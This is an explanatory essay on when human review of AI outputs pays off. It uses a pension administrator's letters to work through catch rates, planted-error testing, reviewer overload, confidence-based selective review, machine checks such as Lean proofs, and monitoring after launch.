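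Some losses can't sensibly be given a monetary value. A company that sends 100,000 letters can treat one ruined retirement as a business expense, even though the person affected can't get that retirement back. For irreversible harm, it is better to set a limit first and compare costs only among the arrangements that meet it. Chatrath and colleagues' method allows for this by capping the chance of a specified severe event or the losses in the worst cases. If no arrangement meets the limit, the deployer should not use the model for that task. The administrator could let the model write ordinary letters and have staff handle offers to give up a guaranteed pension.

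The total number of errors matters as well as the error rate. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on the limits of human review, Naito (2026) argues that where errors do severe harm, people's tolerance depends on how many serious failures occur. If the error rate falls from 2% to 0.2% while the administrator sends 20 times as many letters, twice as many members get a wrong one.

### Measuring what reviewers catch

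The catch rate is often the least certain number in the calculation. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies relevant to accountability for language models and found that technical researchers measure hallucination and bias, but governance researchers do not measure oversight. Even Chatrath and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, that 90% of the cases sent to a clinician would end up right. They calculated that this figure could fall to 68% for Claude Sonnet 5 and about 80% for GPT-5.4 before the system missed the 76% target.

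The most direct way to measure the catch rate is to plant errors, as researchers have done in trials of automation bias. The administrator alters some correct letters, mixes them into the ordinary queue and counts how many the reviewers find. It also needs a way to stop the altered letters from going out. If reviewers find 30 of 50, the best estimate of the catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 45% and 74%. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, this uncertainty doesn't affect the decision, because review pays for itself at any catch rate above 20%. If the model is wrong 0.8% of the time, review needs a catch rate above 50%, and 50 planted errors are too few to show whether the reviewers achieve that.

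Planted errors may also be easier to find than the model's own. To check this, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a conceptual paper on software security, proposes dividing the share of the model's own errors that a reviewer misses by the share of independently planted errors that the same reviewer misses. A result of 1 means the planted errors are a fair test. A result above 1 means the reviewer and the model tend to fail on the same cases, which happens when some cases are hard for both.

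| Type of letter | Letters | Model's errors | Share of errors reviewers miss | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 900 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| Complicated | 100 | 11 | 80% | 8.8 |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 48.5% | 9.7 |

If the administrator plants errors in these letters at random, nine in ten will land in simple letters, and reviewers will miss only 17% of them overall. Reviewers miss 48.5% of the model's own errors, so Ghanem's ratio is about 2.9. From the planted errors, the administrator would estimate a catch rate of 83%, when the real rate is about 52%. To measure the real rate, the administrator needs a second expert to recheck a sample of the letters reviewers approved.

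The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, is much easier to track than the catch rate. It also limits how high the catch rate can be. If the model is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers change 0.5% of letters, they catch at most a quarter of the errors. Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing at all. A high override rate is harder to interpret, because some of the changes may introduce errors into correct letters.

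Short review times are a similar warning sign. If a careful reader needs 12 minutes, a reviewer who approves after 40 seconds has not done a full check. Software can disable the approve button until a minimum time has passed. This prevents the fastest approvals, but a reviewer can still spend the time thinking about something else.

Reviewers can also record their own answer first, as the doctors in the dermatology study did. This is more demanding, but Ghanem cites experiments in which similar designs reduced over-reliance. For the pension letters, it means doing the work twice, which adds about $40 a letter. Doing this for one letter in 20 would add only about $2 to the average cost.

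### When errors are rare or the queue is too long

A catch rate measured during a trial may fall later. Naito cites evidence that people check less when errors are rare, and that they miss a disproportionate share of rare errors. A better model can therefore lower s as well as p, which makes review even less worthwhile than in the basic calculation. Planting errors regularly can counter this, because reviewers then find mistakes often enough to keep looking.

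Catch rates also fall when reviewers have too much to read. Naito expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the time each one needs and C is the reviewers' total time. Suppose the administrator has three reviewers who each spend six hours a day on letters. They have 1,080 minutes between them, enough for 90 letters at 12 minutes each. If the administrator starts sending 180 letters a day, each letter gets 6 minutes, and the catch rate might fall from 60% to 30%.

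With a model that is wrong 2% of the time, errors over ten days would double from 18 to 36. Reviewers would catch about 11 either way, so the number they missed would rise from 7 to 25. A manager who counted only the errors caught would see no change.

Naito supports this argument with evidence from patent offices. When examiners were promoted and given fewer hours for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Hiring may not solve the problem for long, because it usually adds capacity linearly while the workload can grow exponentially. In Naito's model, if the workload grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays the same, doubling the number of reviewers delays the problem by 2.6 years.

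Naito has not fitted the model to real data, and the model applies mainly to institutions that must accept whatever people send. Applications to one such institution, the Japan Patent Office, reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the November figure, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A pension administrator has more control because it can choose to send letters no faster than its staff can check them.

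### Reviewing only the uncertain cases

Selective review also saves reviewers' time, by sending a person only the cases most likely to be wrong. Under the same test and figures as above, a letter is worth reviewing if its own chance of being wrong is above 0.67%, meaning that a well-calibrated model is less than 99.3% confident in it. This is the scoring rule for abstention, with dollars in place of points.

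Suppose the model is wrong in 20 of 1,000 letters, and the administrator reviews the 200 with the lowest confidence scores. Those 200 letters might contain 16 of the errors if the scores are informative, but will contain about 4 if the scores are useless.

| Arrangement | Errors that get through | Cost per letter |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | $100 |
| Review all 1,000 letters | 8 | $60 |
| Review 200, informative confidence | 10.4 | $56 |
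| Review 200, useless confidence | 17.6 | $92 |

Selective review is slightly cheaper than full review when the scores are informative, but it lets more errors through, so a deployer with a strict limit on severe errors might still prefer to review everything. Selective review with informative scores should also help reviewers stay alert, because 8% of the letters they read would contain an error, compared with 2% under full review. The table doesn't include this benefit.

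The threshold of 99.3% makes calibration a serious problem. To confirm that letters marked 99.8% are that reliable, the administrator would have to check about 1,500 of them without finding an error. If the scores are uniformly too high, the administrator can measure the error rate at each level and move the threshold, but this doesn't work if the model is just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

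Across the 16 systems that Chatrath and colleagues tested, a system's accuracy had almost no relationship to how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Some Gemini models gave 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence levels, and it could meet the target only if every case went to a clinician.

A deployer can also look for signs of doubt by asking the model the same question ten times and checking whether the answers agree, or by measuring how many of an answer's claims the source documents support. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that the first method can't catch an error the model makes consistently, and that the second needs documents that contain the right answer. They recommend using the deployer's own cases to set the threshold for either method, according to how harmful false alarms are compared with missed errors.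 Whichever method the deployer uses, it should also review a random sample of the cases the method doesn't flag, since those contain the confident errors.

A person can also review only some stages of the work. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had AI agents carry out social science studies from the research question to the finished paper. When the agents worked without human approval, 72 of 100 runs had a critical failure, such as an invented reference or a conclusion that the results did not support. In another 100 runs, a person had to approve the question, the method and the final paper, while fixed computer code handled the data and statistics, and 16 had a critical failure.

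The fixed code probably accounts for some of the improvement, since a further 80 runs suggested that both changes helped. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how the reviewers behaved, so their experiment doesn't provide a catch rate. But it suggests that a few well-placed approvals can prevent many failures, at least in work where an early mistake ruins everything that follows.

### Checks by machine

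Some checks don't need a person. A pension figure follows from a formula, so ordinary software can recalculate it at almost no cost. Suppose the software catches 8 of the 20 errors in every 1,000 letters, and reviewers working alone would catch 12. If their 12 include the same 8, reviewers now catch only 4 more, which prevents $20,000 of harm for $20,000 of their time. Human review, clearly worthwhile before the software check, now only breaks even. The administrator therefore has to test its reviewers again after adding the check.

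Mathematics has the most powerful checks of this kind. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs as computer code, and software then checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), this reduces the need for repeated manual checking. An unreliable author also matters much less, because Lean rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that an AI agent using Lean solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars per problem.

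OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger release on 6 October 2026, containing a broad range of new results from an internal model. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the manuscripts covered 372 problems, and OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, reports that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. None of the three withdrawn papers did. A complete Lean proof of their results would have exposed the sign error before publication.

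Lean can verify that a proof is valid, but not that it proves the right statement, so someone still has to compare the statement in the code with the one in the paper. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), written four days after the release, reported that nobody had yet done this for OpenAI's results.

Xena, quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), reports that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that the code covered the paper's main theorem.

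The same limit applies to simpler checks. If the administrator's software uses last year's pension rules, it will approve every letter that makes the same mistake. Ghanem argues that a machine can check an output only against a stated requirement, so a person must remain responsible for whether the requirement is right.

A second language model can check things that fixed software can't, such as whether a letter is misleading, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Ghanem cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining five versions brought less than half the improvement that researchers would expect if the versions failed independently. Ghanem's ratio applies to a checking model as well as to a human reviewer, and a deployer should measure it again whenever either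 model changes.

### Reviewers who know less than the model

These calculations all assume that someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists in theoretical physics for 50 unpublished problems with known answers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. An automated analysis of the answers later showed that two problems left a choice of convention open, so the grading key allows for the choices the systems made.

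A reviewer who knew only one convention could have rejected a correct answer to either problem. The specialists had chosen the problems from their own fields and worked out the answers in advance, which is more preparation than most reviewers get. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems, so few people could have reviewed the whole set by solving it themselves.

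Other physics tests contain outright errors. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an audit of 230 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written test. The audit rejected 98 questions, attributing 86 to errors in the test, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47% to 79%.

Errors in an answer key can reverse a deployer's decision. If the administrator's answer key is wrong for 1% of the test letters, a model with a true error rate of 0.2% will appear wrong about 1.2% of the time. That is above the break-even point of 0.67%, so the administrator would pay for unnecessary review, and the reviewers may make the same mistakes that are in the answer key.

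The remedy is to treat a disagreement as an open question. Another expert can examine both answers, without knowing which came from the model, and look for the step where they diverge. Finding one faulty step is often easier than solving the whole problem. If nobody on the staff can find such a step, human review adds little, and the deployer has to rely on machine checks or wait to see whether the answer works in practice. If neither is possible and an error would do serious harm, the deployer should not use the model for the task.

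People may still know better than the model which problem needs solving. Chandra and colleagues observe that a physicist must choose a good question and turn it into a calculation before solving it, and conclude that research still needs human experts. A pensions adviser may calculate less accurately than the model but know that a member who asks about retiring at 60 is really worried about a sick spouse.

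### Measuring again after launch

The error rate and catch rate can both change after launch. Chatrath and colleagues distinguish changes that require new tests from those that don't. If only the cost of review or the required reliability changes, the deployer can redo the calculation with its existing results. If the deployer changes the definition of an error, it can regrade its stored outputs, provided it kept enough information. If the model, its tools or the kind of case changes significantly, the deployer has to run the tests again.

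Suppose the administrator has a model that is wrong 0.2% of the time and, after withdrawing review in stages as Utah plans to, checks 100 random letters a month. The administrator could bring back full review whenever a month's sample contains two or more harmful errors. If the error rate stayed at 0.2%, this rule would raise a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the rate rose to 2%, the rule would have about a 60% chance of catching the rise in the first month, assuming the checkers notice every error in the sample.

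By then, at 2,000 letters a month, about 40 members would have received a wrong letter. The administrator should therefore keep a copy of every letter and the data it was based on, so it can find those members and write to them before they retire.
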